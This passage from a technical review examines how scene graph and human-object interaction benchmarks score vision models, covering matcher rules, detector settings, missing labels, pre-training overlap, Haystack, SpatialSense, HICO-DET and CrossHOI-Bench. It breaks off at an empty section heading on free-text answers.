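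Neau takes the 12.3-point drop as a measure of how much the novel score depends on labels for "on", "of" and "in". Deleting such common words also shrinks the training set, so some of the loss may come from having less data. Even so, the experiment is a stricter test of unseen relations than the usual protocol, which deletes the exact words and leaves the synonyms. The retrained model doesn't lead on novel recall, and Neau doesn't claim that it does, but its mean recall is well above OvSGTR's, at 7.2% against 1.9%.

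A mean recall of 7.2% on novel predicates is still low. It shows that a model can transfer something to predicates without labels, but it would be a weak basis for relying on those predicates in practice.

### Two scoring rules that move the results

In detection mode, the standard matcher accepts any box with enough overlap and the right name, and lets several predicted boxes match one object. Suppose a detector draws three boxes around the child and three around the van. The model can then submit a different predicate for each of the nine pairs of boxes. The rule that allows only one predicate per pair therefore does little to limit guessing, since one correct guess out of nine earns full credit.

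Neau found that this happens often. On the VG150 test set, each annotated object that OvSGTR recovered had an average of 2.99 matching detections. When he allowed only one detection per object, as object detection benchmarks have done for years, OvSGTR's recall at 50 fell by 12.0% and its novel recall by 13.5%. The drop in overall recall was about 2.4 points, roughly what Chen and colleagues gained by moving to a larger image encoder. Neau used the most lenient way of enforcing the rule. A stricter version, which ignores object names when it assigns boxes, cut recall in one case from 25.5% to 15.2%.

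The detector's settings matter because a model can recognize a relation only if the detector finds both objects. If a detector finds each object 80% of the time, and misses are independent, it finds both objects of a pair only 64% of the time. Neau calls the share of annotated relations with both objects detected "pair recall", and no relation model's recall can exceed it.

With its usual settings, Grounding DINO kept about 97 boxes per image and reached a pair recall of 82%. A YOLO-family detector kept 27 boxes and reached 64%, but when Neau let it keep as many boxes as Grounding DINO, its pair recall rose to 83%. Chen and colleagues state that they keep the top 100 objects per image, but according to Neau, many papers leave out such settings.

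Neau overstates his case somewhat by comparing this 19-point range with the 4.3 points between published methods. The 4.3 points separate the basic version of OvSGTR from INOVA, whereas the scores in the table above range from 15.6% to 27.9%. Pair recall also sets only an upper limit on a model's score. If a model kept recovering the same fraction of the available relations, raising that limit from 64% to 83% would increase a recall of 20% to about 26%. That six-point gain is still larger than the gap between most neighbouring methods, so a difference of two or three points on this test may have little to do with how well the models recognise relations.

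### How much the training data resembles the test

A model can also benefit from practising on the same kinds of annotation that the test uses, even if it has never met the test images. Neau measures this with what he calls shared triplet mass. If n(t) is the number of times a triplet of object names and predicate t occurs in the training data, T is the set of triplets in the training data, and B is the set that the benchmark annotates, then

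shared triplet mass = Σ n(t) over t in both T and B / Σ n(t) over t in T.

Suppose a training set has 60 examples of (man, riding, horse), 30 of (van, on, road) and 10 of (child, reaching under, van). If the benchmark's annotations include the first two triplets, the shared mass is 90%, because 90 of the 100 training examples have one of these triplets. Only the labels have to match, so the benchmark can show a different man on a different horse in a different photograph.

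The VG150 training set, on which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned OvSGTR, has a shared mass of 90.9% with the VG150 test set, compared with 12.8% for Neau's training data. The 90.9% covers all 50 predicates, but deleting the novel labels removes their triplets from fine-tuning, so the figure mainly indicates how familiar the base predicates are.

Neau then tested both models on other datasets, with boxes supplied. OvSGTR also received the object names, which Neau's model never uses.

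| Benchmark | OvSGTR: shared mass | OvSGTR: R@50 | OvSGTR: mR@50 | Neau's model: shared mass | Neau's model: R@50 | Neau's model: mR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG150 | 90.9 | 39.9 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 53.3 | 28.2 |
| PSG | 8.6 | 28.7 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 40.1 | 30.6 |
| IndoorVG | 10.4 | 48.1 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 52.7 | 29.5 |

OvSGTR has lower recall on PSG than on VG150, as one would expect outside its training dataset. But its recall on IndoorVG is higher than on VG150, even though the shared triplet mass is only 10.4%. Shared triplet mass therefore doesn't predict its recall across benchmarks. Predicate overlap alone fits these scores somewhat better. IndoorVG's predicates cover 95.7% of the relations in the VG150 training set, and PSG's cover 57.3%. Object names also predict the annotated predicates about as well on IndoorVG as on VG150, and much less well on PSG. With only three benchmarks,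 both explanations are just plausible guesses.

The comparison between the two models is also uneven. Neau ran OvSGTR in its open-vocabulary relation mode. The mode's name suggests that this version was fine-tuned without labels for "on", "of" and "in". If so, it was at a disadvantage against a model trained with labels for all three. The object names gave OvSGTR an advantage, but it is unclear how far the two effects cancel out.

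Chen and colleagues' results on GQA200 support the same conclusion without depending on Neau's model. This benchmark has 100 predicates and uses Visual Genome images with a different set of labels. In detection mode, OvSGTR pre-trained on automatically generated scene graphs, but not on GQA200, had a recall at 50 of 11.6%, which rose to 32.8% after fine-tuning on GQA200's training set. With boxes and names supplied, fine-tuning raised recall from 38.0% to 60.7%. Some of this improvement will come from better recognition and some from learning which words GQA200's labels tend to use.

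Fine-tuning Neau's model on each benchmark raised its recall in detection mode by 3.5 points on VG150, 9.9 on PSG and 6.3 on IndoorVG. Mean recall rose by 1.7 points on PSG but fell by 4.1 on VG150 and 3.0 on IndoorVG. On those two benchmarks, the model got better at predicting the predicates annotators used most often and worse at the rest.

### The fivefold gap

Neau estimates from a single experiment that gains on familiar data are about five times as large as gains elsewhere. He trained his model on half of the relation dataset he had generated, then on all of it, and measured the improvement on held-out images from that dataset and on VG150 and PSG.

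| Relative gain from doubling the data | R@50 | mR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the same dataset | +15% | +56% |
| VG150 and PSG | +2.5% to +3.8% | +9.9% to +11.9% |

The values in the first row are about four to six times those in the second. Neau's explanation is that the model also learns that dataset's label wording from the extra images, which helps on held-out images with the same wording but not on VG150 or PSG.

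In a second experiment, Neau removed a surplus of automatically generated "left of" and "right of" labels from the training data. Mean recall rose by 27% on the same dataset but fell by between 0.3% and 5.9% on the other benchmarks. The 0.3% loss is within the 1.3% that Neau treats as noise, but the 5.9% loss is not, so a developer who relied on results from the same dataset would have picked the version that did worse elsewhere. Removing the labels also raised the share of training relations that use PSG's predicates from 27.3% to 39.4%, but this closer match in vocabulary was evidently not enough to improve transfer.

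The factor of five comes from one change to one model, using labels that a vision-language model generated, so readers can't use it to convert OvR-SGG scores. But the direction of the result agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on GQA200, and that is a good reason to ask for a test on a second dataset before accepting a gain of a few points on VG150.

### What the protocol establishes, and what pre-training hides

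Despite these problems, OvR-SGG does distinguish models with a fixed predicate classifier from those that match features to text. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, every model with a fixed classifier scored zero on the novel predicates, even when it received the boxes and names, while OvSGTR scored above zero. Matching features to text therefore lets a model use predicates that have no labels in its fine-tuning data. Because the protocol withholds the same labels from every model, it can also show which methods preserve that ability during fine-tuning, provided that they all use the same split, detector settings and matcher, and report mean recall.

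It is much harder to say whether the model had met those relations earlier. Chen and colleagues ran OvSGTR with different amounts of preparation, and novel recall at 50 depended almost entirely on it:

| Preparation of OvSGTR (smaller encoder) | Novel R@50 |
|---|---|
| No pre-training on relations | 0.00% |
| Pre-training on image captions, no teacher during fine-tuning | 0.10% |
| Pre-training on image captions, with teacher | 13.45% |
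| Pre-training on MegaSG, with teacher | 17.02% |

Without the pre-training on relations, OvSGTR did no better than the fixed classifiers, although it could still match features to text. It learned to recognise "novel" predicates either from triplets that a parser had extracted from captions, or from MegaSG, a collection of images for which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the scene graphs. Chen and colleagues excluded MegaSG images that closely resembled the VG150 test images, but they don't describe removing the 15 novel predicates.

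Neau built his dataset from a large part of MegaSG, where "on" makes up 23.2% of the relations in the original labels. The protocol counts "on" as unseen, but it was one of the two most common labels in the data used to train OvSGTR's better version before the test. The 17.02% is therefore better evidence that OvSGTR retained "on" from that training than that it can recognize a new relation.

Test images can also end up in the training data. Visual Genome and COCO, a widely used image collection, contain many of the same photographs under different file names. Neau found no overlap by comparing file names, so he used a table of 51,498 matching images to find the duplicates. Salzmann and colleagues used an image-similarity filter to remove images that overlapped with one of their test sets, which took 6,587 images out of the VG150 training set and 17,727 out of the full Visual Genome set.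 They note that not all earlier work removed such images.

Filtering becomes impractical with a general vision-language model. Qwen3-VL had finished training before Xiao and colleagues deleted any labels. Without further training, its mean recall at 50 was 22.9% on the novel predicates and 17.9% on the base predicates. The division into base and novel reflects what VG150's fine-tuning data contains, so it did not determine which words were familiar to a model that had not used that data. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on the base labels made the division matter, and mean recall on the novel predicates dropped to 7.8%.

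To test such a model on relations it was never trained on, researchers would have to search all its training data for the predicates, their synonyms and pictures that show them, then retrain it without them. Neau did a version of this for the relation labels of a model with 53 million parameters, but he hasn't yet tried it for all the predicates in the four main benchmarks he uses.

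## Haystack and SpatialSense: tests with checked negatives

Recall on held-out predicates still depends on which relations the annotators chose to write down. An image with N objects has N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so an image with ten objects has 90. With a list of 50 predicates, an annotator would have to answer 90 × 50 = 4,500 yes-or-no questions to label that image completely. If the annotator writes down only six triplets, 4,494 questions are left unanswered. Most of the answers would be "no" and some would be "yes", but the dataset leaves both blank.

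The blanks are not random. According to *Haystack*, annotators who look at a whole image and choose from a long list tend to pick broad predicates such as "on" or "beside". PSG's annotators were encouraged to use more informative ones, but "on", "beside" and "over" still make up 52% of its labels, and more than a quarter of its predicates have fewer than 100 labels each. A model that got only those three predicates right would have a recall of 0.42.

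### What the blanks do to a score

Suppose the photograph with ten objects has six annotated triplets, and two models each output twelve triplets that include five of those six. Model A's other seven are true relations that nobody labelled, while Model B's other seven are false.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated triplets found | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Other triplets | 7 true | 7 false |
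| Recall | 83% | 83% |
| Precision, if every blank counts as false | 42% | 42% |
| Real precision | 100% | 42% |

Neither recall nor precision that counts unlabelled relations as false distinguishes the two models. Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019) criticise recall at K for this reason in *SpatialSense*. They add that K is hard to choose because many spatial relations hold in any image.

The blanks also affect training. Lorenz (2026), in *Expressive scene graph generation for rich visual understanding*, argues that models trained on sparse labels learn to ignore relations that exist, without hurting their benchmark scores. The likely reason is that the test annotators left out the same kinds of relation.

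Neau measured how much of a model's output falls on object pairs that annotators left unlabeled. He ran a variant of his relation model on 2,173 PSG test images and kept every triplet above a confidence threshold. This left 39,516 triplets, or about 18 per image, compared with about six per image from the annotators. Of these, 11.1% matched an annotated triplet. Another 10.6% fell on an annotated pair but had a different predicate, often a near-synonym or a broader term. The remaining 78.3% fell on pairs that nobody had annotated in either direction.

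The triplets in that last group are unscored, so they could be true or false. After calibration against relations that people had checked, the model's own confidence scores suggest that about 41% of all 39,516 triplets are true and the rest are false. That would be some 16,300 true triplets, nearly four times the 4,376 that matched a label. These estimates depend on a fairly lenient threshold. When Neau raised the threshold until the model output about six triplets per image, 19.8% matched a label.

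### One predicate at a time

Before Haystack, researchers had tried other ways to handle missing labels. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the UnRel dataset has exhaustive labels for only 76 unusual relation triplets, such as (car, under, elephant). Open Images includes some negative labels, but its annotators checked relations only between objects already confirmed to be in the image, which covers about 43% of the object labels.

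The University of Augsburg group that built Haystack changed the annotator's task to judging whether a given predicate fits a highlighted pair of objects. A "no" is an explicit negative, a relation that a person checked and marked as absent.

Rare relations are hard to find by browsing, so the group used a model to search SA-1B, a collection of more than 11 million images. They sorted the images into 50 clusters by visual similarity, discarded unsuitable clusters such as logos, and sampled evenly from the rest to keep the images varied. A segmentation model then outlined the objects, on average 16 per image, which gives about 240 ordered pairs. VCTree, a relation model trained on PSG, scored every pair for every predicate. The group divided each score by VCTree's "no relation" score and showed annotators the candidates with the highest ratios. They later retrained VCTree on the annotators'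 answers to improve the search.

By Neau's count, Haystack has 2,870 positives and 23,174 explicit negatives on 11,368 images. This is only about two checked answers per image, but they cover relations that are rare in PSG's test set. Haystack has more than ten times as many examples of "cooking" and "climbing" as that test set.

Across the rare predicates, only 9% of the candidates that VCTree ranked as likely examples during the search were correct.

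### What the new measures showed

Because its negatives are checked, *Haystack* can test whether a model separates true from false uses of a single predicate. Its main measure, P-AUC, is the area under the ROC curve for that predicate. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive pair scores higher than a randomly chosen negative pair. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

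Suppose two pairs that show "eating" get scores of 0.04 and 0.02, and three pairs that don't show it get 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. There are six ways to match a positive with a negative, and the positive has the higher score in five of them, so P-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. P-AUC compares scores for "eating" only with one another, so it doesn't matter that they are all tiny or whether "on" scores higher than "eating" on every pair.

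A second measure covers the competition between predicates. For each pair, the model ranks all n predicates, with 0 for the highest score and n − 1 for the lowest. Predicate Discrimination Disadvantage (PDD) is defined in the paper as a sum over cut-offs, which simplifies to

PDD_p = (average rank of p on the pairs where p is true) / (n − 1).

With 56 predicates, a PDD of 0.19 means that about ten others outrank the correct one on average. A companion measure, Predicate Dominance Overestimation (PDO), captures the opposite fault, ranking a predicate high where it is false. PDO is not fully robust to the balance of positives and negatives, although the paper describes it as robust. If a model always ranks a predicate first, that predicate's PDO is 0.5 when half the checked pairs are positive and 0.9 when a tenth are. PDO is therefore better suited to comparing two models on one predicate than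 to comparing predicates.

The table gives VCTree's results for some rare predicates. Recall comes from the PSG test set and the other columns from Haystack. The last column is PDD multiplied by 55.

| Predicate | R@50 | P-AUC | Predicates ranked above it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| about to hit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 14 |
| eating | 0.02 | 0.90 | 10 |
| playing with | 0.00 | 0.91 | 24 |
| climbing | 0.00 | 0.67 | 46 |
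| drinking | 0.00 | 0.49 | 28 |
| chasing | 0.00 | 0.42 | 40 |

A predicate can have zero recall for different reasons. VCTree separates true from false cases of "playing with" well, but it gives many other predicates higher scores on the same pair, so the right answer never reaches the top 50. A better way of ranking predicates might fix this. It would not help with "chasing", because there the model separates true from false cases no better than guessing.

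Over the 26 rare predicates in the *Haystack* results, mean P-AUC was 0.63 for VCTree, 0.58 for GPSNet and 0.57 for the *Neural Motifs* model, all closer to guessing than to perfect separation. These scores are too low to support, as a general statement, the paper's conclusion that existing models already appear to have a fundamental understanding of individual predicates. However, the negatives are harder than average because they are pairs that VCTree had proposed, and randomly chosen pairs would probably give higher values. The search would also have missed any true relation that VCTree scored very low, because annotators would never have seen it.

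### One set of predictions, two precisions

Neau used Haystack to show how much a model's score depends on the treatment of unlabelled pairs. He measured average precision, which falls when a model ranks false answers above true ones. The same predictions scored 0.035 when he counted every unlabelled pair as false and 0.56 when he used only the checked pairs.

The lower number is very little evidence of how good the model is. An image with 240 pairs and 56 predicates has more than 13,000 possible answers, and annotators checked about two of them, so almost any prediction counts as an error. But 0.56 isn't the precision to expect in ordinary use either, because annotators checked pairs that a search had selected as plausible. Neau also reports a higher figure for his released model in his main results, 72.6% averaged over 55 predicates. He doesn't explain why this differs from 0.56, though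 a different averaging method could account for it.

On that average, OvSGTR scored 52.1%, and its mean P-AUC was 0.84 against 0.94 for Neau's model. Part of this lead could come from the way Neau's system discards unlikely pairs before it scores predicates. It left 11% of the checked answers unscored, and Neau gave those a score of zero. Most checked answers are negatives, so zero is usually right, but it counts as a miss when the relation is true.

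Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. As Neau points out, a model whose scores were all too low to assert any relation could still rank well. A developer who wants to know how often a system will report a false relation also has to set a threshold and count the errors above it.

### Relations chosen to fool a program

Haystack's negatives came from a model's mistakes, while Yang and colleagues got theirs by asking people for false statements about spatial relations. They wanted relations that can't be guessed from the objects' names and positions, which are scarce in ordinary annotations. In Visual Genome, 66% of the spatial relations are "on", and 89% of the relations that involve a table describe something on it.

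An annotator received an image and a request for either a true or a false relation. The annotator clicked on two objects, typed their names and chose one of nine spatial predicates. A program presented as a robot then predicted whether the relation was true, using only the words and the two clicked positions. If the prediction was correct, the program displayed the cue that had revealed the answer, and the annotator tried again. In one example, an annotator claimed that a stove was on a fridge, and the program correctly classified the relation as false. Other workers checked the relations and drew the boxes, and the researchers periodically retrained the program so that annotators couldn't keep exploiting one weakness.

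SpatialSense has 17,498 relations on 11,569 images. Half of the relations for each predicate are true and half are false, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Many of the false ones are believable, such as a dog being "in" the water when it is standing on a pier.

To measure the effect of the game, the researchers also collected relations without the robot and compared equal-sized samples. A model that received only the object names and the predicate got 69.2% right on the ordinary relations and 56.4% on the adversarial ones. A model that received positions instead of names got 71.3% and 65.2%. The game therefore removed most of the advantage a model gets from names, but much less of the advantage it gets from positions.

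The next table shows accuracy on SpatialSense. The last two models are those that Neau tested in 2026.

| System | Uses the image | Trained on SpatialSense | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | no | yes | 60.1 |
| Boxes only | no | yes | 68.8 |
| Names and boxes | no | yes | 71.1 |
| DRNet, the best relation model in 2019 | yes | yes | 71.3 |
| OvSGTR | yes | no | 59.0 |
| Neau's model | yes | no | 62.5 |
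| People | yes | no | 94.6 |

In Yang and colleagues' 2019 tests, the best model, which used the image, scored 0.2 points higher than a baseline that used only object names and bounding boxes. All five relation models they tested also tended to fail on the same examples as the boxes-only baseline, which suggests that the models relied heavily on position.

Seven years later, both models Neau tested scored below that baseline, even though they had the image. This shows that broad training on relations hasn't taught either model to judge spatial predicates reliably. For "under", "above" and "to the right of", OvSGTR separated true relations from false ones no better than chance. The result doesn't prove that newer models use the image less than older ones, because the baseline was trained on SpatialSense's own examples and the two models were not. The test sets may also differ, since Neau used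 2,758 relations and the original split reserved 20% of the dataset, or about 3,500.

Neau also reports an area under the curve of 0.690 for his model. This is a different measure from the 68.8%, and he doesn't claim that his model did better. He notes that a score at this level is no evidence of visual spatial reasoning, since a system can reach it without the image.

He used the same dataset to show the effect of a model learning annotators' habits. His model adds a score for how likely a pair is to have a label at all. This score improved recall on benchmarks built from ordinary annotations, but removing it improved the separation of true from false relations on SpatialSense by 0.03 to 0.05 for every directional predicate. Only the two contact predicates got worse. Pooled over all nine predicates, the change was just 0.005, so an overall average would have hidden these differences. A developer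 who tuned the model for recall would keep a component that makes it worse at judging whether one object is behind or above another.

### Recovering what annotators missed

*ReLIC-SGG* treats unlabelled relations as unknown during training and estimates the probability that each one is true. The estimate goes up if the phrase fits the image and related phrases also score well. For example, support for "standing on" raises the estimate for "on", because the first implies the second. The estimate goes down if a contradictory phrase, such as "behind" for "in front of", has strong support. Relations that are probably true then act as positive examples, those that are probably false act as negatives, and uncertain ones have less influence.

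To test this, the researchers checked some confident predictions that had no label and measured what share of the verified missing relations each method recovered. Their model recovered 45.7%, compared with 34.2% for the best earlier method and 21.4% for *Neural Motifs*. The test addresses a gap in standard recall, but the evidence is weak because the paper doesn't give the number of checked relations or name the models whose predictions supplied them. If most came from the new model, the test was biased in its favor.

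Like recall, the measure also doesn't penalize false predictions. Raising the number of candidate phrases per pair from 15 to 30 increased recovery from 45.7% to 46.3%, but it also increased the share of redundant or contradictory predictions from 9.3% to 15.4%. Reporting both numbers helps, but a redundant prediction can be true, and neither number would reflect the error if a plausible false relation contradicted nothing.

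### Better labels for the same list

None of these checks adds a relation to the test's vocabulary. Yang and colleagues let annotators type any object name, which produced 3,679 different names, but limited them to nine predicates so that each predicate would have enough examples. This meant giving up finer distinctions such as "lean on" and "sit on". For the child and the van, an annotator could enter "next to" but not "reaching under".

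Haystack keeps PSG's 56 predicates so that models trained on PSG can run on it unchanged. Its annotators found some of these predicates hard to apply, so the researchers let them describe example relations in their own words. "Playing", for instance, became "engaged in activity using", which was easier to tell from "playing with". The published dataset uses the original labels.

The group also filtered out proposals whose subject and predicate, or predicate and object, occurred together at most once in PSG. This removed nonsense such as a table drinking water, but it could also remove a real event that PSG's annotators had rarely recorded.

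The annotation screen had the same limit. An annotator could mark that a proposed predicate was wrong and that another would fit, but could not write down which one. An annotator shown the child beside the van with the predicate "climbing" would correctly reject it. Haystack would gain a reliable negative for "climbing" but still have no label for a child reaching under a van.

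## HICO-DET and CrossHOI-Bench: several right answers for one interaction

Human-object interaction detection is a form of relation recognition in which the subject is always a person and the predicate is a verb. A system must draw one box around the person and another around the object, then name what the person is doing with it, as in (person, riding, horse). People often do several things with an object at once, such as holding a surfboard while jumping on it, so a test that accepts only one verb can mark a correct answer wrong.

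The usual benchmark for this task is HICO-DET. *Learning to Detect Human-Object Interactions* (2017) introduced it by having online workers draw boxes on HICO, an older collection that had labels only for whole images. HICO-DET has 47,776 images and more than 150,000 annotated person–object pairs, according to *Transferable Interactiveness Knowledge for Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2018). Its 117 verbs and 80 kinds of object would allow 9,360 combinations, but the benchmark includes only 600. According to the survey *Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2020), HICO's makers chose verbs that people commonly use with each object. They also gave every object a "no interaction" class, so 80 of the 600 classes contain no action.

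### A measure that penalises unlabelled answers

HICO-DET uses mean average precision (mAP), which, unlike recall, counts a true but unlabelled prediction as an error. A prediction is correct if its class matches a label and both boxes overlap the annotated ones by at least 0.5. For each class, the scorer sorts the predictions by confidence and calculates precision p and recall r at each point in the list. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Training-Free Human-Object Interaction Detection*, give the formula as

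AP = (1/11) Σ max p(r) over r ≥ t, for t = 0, 0.1, …, 1.

The mean of AP over the 600 classes is the mAP.

Lei, Wang and Tan (2025), in *CrossHOI-Bench*, describe a HICO-DET photograph in which a person is cutting a cake with a knife. The annotators labelled "cut cake" but not "cut with knife". Suppose the rest of the test set has two labelled cases of "cut with knife", and a VLM finds both of them and the one in this photograph. All three predictions are true, but if the model is most confident about the unlabelled one, precision is 0 after one prediction, 1/2 after two and 2/3 after three, so AP for the class is 0.67 instead of 1. If a VLM wrote "slicing" for the cake, that word isn't one of the 117 verbs, so the scorer would have to ignore it unless somebody had decided that it means "cut".

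*Detecting and Recognizing Human-Object Interactions* (2017) had already noted that HICO-DET doesn't label every object. Lei and colleagues checked 200 random test images to see how common such gaps are. In 58 images, some people or objects had no label, and in 49, a labelled pair lacked some of its actions. In 41, the action was unclear from the photograph, such as whether someone was boarding an airplane or getting off it, and more complete labelling would not solve this problem.

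### Withheld combinations and withheld verbs

*Detecting Human-Object Interactions via Functional Generalization* (2019) reports that 138 of the 600 classes have fewer than ten training examples. The usual zero-shot test removes the training labels for 120 combinations, starting with rare ones. Their verbs and objects still occur in other classes, so only the combination is new. Another split withholds whole verbs, which affects 84 classes and comes closer to testing unseen relations.

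The table shows mAP for two trained models and for Cai and colleagues' system, which uses a VLM not trained on HICO-DET's labels.

| Model | Withheld combinations | Other classes | Withheld verbs | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-HOI, a fine-tuned VLM with a separate detector | 43.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 | 45.7 |
| LINK, a specialist detector | 38.5 | 40.3 | 27.2 | 38.4 |
| Cai and colleagues' system, untrained | 40.2 | 31.5 | 33.9 | 33.1 |

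The trained models score only about 2 points lower on withheld combinations, but 9 to 11 points lower on withheld verbs. The first figure understates the loss because the withheld combinations seem to be easier classes to begin with. The untrained system, which learned from none of these labels, scores almost 9 points higher on the withheld combinations than on the other classes. Relative to that baseline, the trained models lose 10 or 11 points on withheld combinations, about as much as on withheld verbs. Other untrained models also score higher on the withheld combinations, but only by 2 to 7 points, so the size of this adjusted loss is uncertain.

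SWiG-HOI, a benchmark made for open-vocabulary tests, has more than 5,500 interaction classes, about nine times as many as HICO-DET. Its class list is still fixed, and its scorer still requires an exact match. It also has only one annotated person per image, so it can't show whether a model assigns each action to the right person.

### How CrossHOI-Bench builds a question

Lei and colleagues built CrossHOI-Bench to compare VLMs with specialist detectors, which are models trained for this one task. Its main part has 1,274 questions based on HICO-DET's test images. Each question has four options, and more than one can be correct. The procedure had four steps:

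1. The researchers removed easy scenes, such as one person doing something obvious against a plain background.
2. For each remaining question, they took HICO-DET's labels as correct options and collected other plausible actions for the same object as possible wrong ones.
3. GPT-4.1 picked out the candidates that clearly did not fit the image. Two more VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and GPT-4o, checked these, and a candidate stayed only if both judged it wrong.
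4. Four people checked every question and decided by majority vote. They added true interactions that HICO-DET had missed and accepted both readings of an ambiguous scene, such as boarding and exiting. They also added harder wrong options, including the actions of people nearby and lookalikes such as "hug" for "hold".

The human checkers changed 38% of all options and more than half of the wrong ones. The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to help screen the options and also tested it on the benchmark, which could have given it an advantage. But when they rebuilt 12% of the questions without using it, it scored slightly higher, at 57.5% compared with 56.3%.

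### Scoring several correct answers

If P is the set of options a model picks and G is the set of correct ones, its score on a question is

F1 = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

For the person holding a surfboard while jumping, a model that picks only "jump" gets 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. Instance-F1 is the average of this score over all questions. Exact match gives credit only if P and G are identical.

F1 suits actions that happen together but not ambiguous scenes. Boarding and exiting are alternatives, but a model that sensibly picks one gets an F1 of 0.67 and no exact match.

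F1 also rewards models for picking too many options. In the main benchmark, 2,330 of the 5,096 options are correct, so picking every option would give a Micro-F1 (F1 pooled over all questions) of 2 × 2,330 / (5,096 + 2,330), or 63%. Five of the eight VLMs that Lei and colleagues tested scored below that, even when given the person's box. Under exact match, picking every option would be right only on questions where all four options are correct.

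This also happens to some extent in practice. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions made from HICO-DET's training images, then tested it on questions made from SWiG-HOI about interactions between people. Its recall rose from 61% to 93%, while its precision fell from 72% to 59%. Micro-F1 rose from 66.4% to 72.4%, but exact match fell from 34.5% to 27.3%.

### Why the ranking changes

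On HICO-DET, Lei and colleagues report that general-purpose VLMs score around 15% mAP, while the specialist ADA-CM has a published score of 38.4%. On CrossHOI-Bench, the ranking of models depends on how much they have to locate for themselves. The table gives Instance-F1 in percent.

| Model | Type | Person's box supplied | Must find the person | Must find person and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
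| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | VLM | 69.5 | 52.9 | 11.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | VLM | 67.4 | 38.7 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VLM | 57.3 | 30.5 | 10.2 |
| ADA-CM | specialist | 56.3 | 47.8 | 42.1 |
| CMMP | specialist | 55.1 | 46.6 | 41.0 |

With the person's box supplied, the largest VLMs lead by more than 10 points. When the models have to find the person, only Qwen2.5-VL-32B stays ahead of the specialists. Lei and colleagues attribute the VLMs' low scores on HICO-DET to its missing labels. But HICO-DET requires boxes for both the person and the object, and the specialists also win clearly on CrossHOI-Bench when both boxes are required. Much of the change in ranking therefore comes from the easier box requirement rather than the better labels. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B boxes from a separate detector, its score in the last column rose from 11.5% to 45.6%, slightly above ADA-CM's. Its main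 weakness in that test was therefore finding people and objects rather than recognising interactions.

The format also favours VLMs, because they are given the four options. A specialist ranks its own list of classes without being given the options, and an option counts as picked if it is among the specialist's top five predictions. Raising the cutoff from five to ten increased ADA-CM's Instance-F1 from 47.7% to 50.6% when it had to find the person, which cut Qwen2.5-VL-32B's lead by more than half. But ADA-CM's exact-match score fell from 19.1% to 15.5%, so the extra predictions also added wrong answers.

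Specialists do better than VLMs when people close together are doing different things. In 200 such cases, Qwen2.5-VL-32B assigned someone else's action to the target person 44 times, and CMMP did so 30 times. VLMs also tend to name one action and leave out others. In a sample of 200 questions that ADA-CM got right and Qwen2.5-VL-32B got wrong, this explained 54% of the errors.

VLMs did seem to handle other datasets better. On questions based on V-COCO, a smaller benchmark, CMMP's Instance-F1 fell from 46.6% to 28.4% when it had to find the person, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B's stayed at about 53%. Lei and colleagues also report that CMD-SE, a specialist designed for open vocabularies, fell to 7.4% on SWiG-HOI questions. That result is less reliable because it may be based on very few questions: CMD-SE's precision of 100% and recall of 5.7% are what two correct picks out of 35 would give.

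### The same VLM at 16% and 33%

Cai and colleagues show that a VLM's HICO-DET score can double without any change to the labels or the model. When Qwen3.5-9B listed all the people, objects and interactions in a single response, its mAP was 15.6%. Combining eight such responses raised the mAP only to about 20%.

The researchers then had the model locate people and objects first and judge each possible verb separately. For a person and a cake, for example, it would rate "cut" as true, false or unknown, then do the same for every other verb HICO-DET allows with a cake. This raised mAP to 31.5%. Searching for overlooked objects and examining parts of the image more closely raised it to 33.2%.

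Missing labels can't explain this difference, because both scores use the same labels. Part of the gain probably comes from the measure, since mAP rewards ranking many candidates and a single written response contains few. The system also never has to generate a verb itself, because its questions come from the benchmark's list. The researchers used results on HICO-DET's training images to refine the prompts, so the system's development wasn't entirely independent of the benchmark.

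Trained models still score higher than the untrained system. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, the version of DA-HOI in the earlier table scores 46.2% and the best version of LINK scores 49.1%. On the 138 rare classes, the untrained system scores 41.6% and LINK 53.6%, a somewhat smaller gap than over all classes.

Training a VLM for the task can also tie it more closely to the list. *HOID-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model's action label only if it matched the annotation exactly. If the annotation was "cut", a model that wrote "slicing" would get no reward for the verb, so it would learn the annotators' wording along with the task. Zhang and colleagues report up to 55.1% mAP, but they used their own annotations, so this isn't comparable with the scores above.

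### What the options give away

Multiple choice reduces false penalties. If HICO-DET's annotators missed a true verb, the CrossHOI-Bench question should either count it as correct or leave it out, so a model shouldn't lose points for recognising it. But the options also help the model. One question about an apple offers "hold", "cut", "peel" and "no interaction". A model that picks "peel" has recognised peeling among four options, but without them it might have written only "holding".

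Lei and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice is easier than free description and present their benchmark as a diagnostic test. They argue that a poor score is strong evidence that a model would struggle without options, but a good score doesn't show that it would succeed without them.

The main benchmark also keeps HICO-DET's 600 classes. For a truck, these include "load" and "sit on" but not "reach under". If a photograph showed a child reaching under a truck, an annotator who found no suitable verb might choose "no interaction". A model that picked the same option would be scored as correct despite describing the scene wrongly.

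## Free-text answers: scoring a model that is given no list

When a model answers in its own words, the scorer has to decide whether those words are right. Suppose an annotator labelled a photograph (person, swinging, baseball bat) and a model outputs "holding". The answer is true but leaves out the swing. A scorer can compare "holding" with the annotator's word, compare it with the photograph, or use another model to check whether it is true. These methods can score the same answer differently, and the choice between them can change which of two models scores higher.

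Much of the evidence comes from Neau, who built his relation model, RelateAnything, to work without a benchmark's list of predicates.

### What RelateAnything outputs

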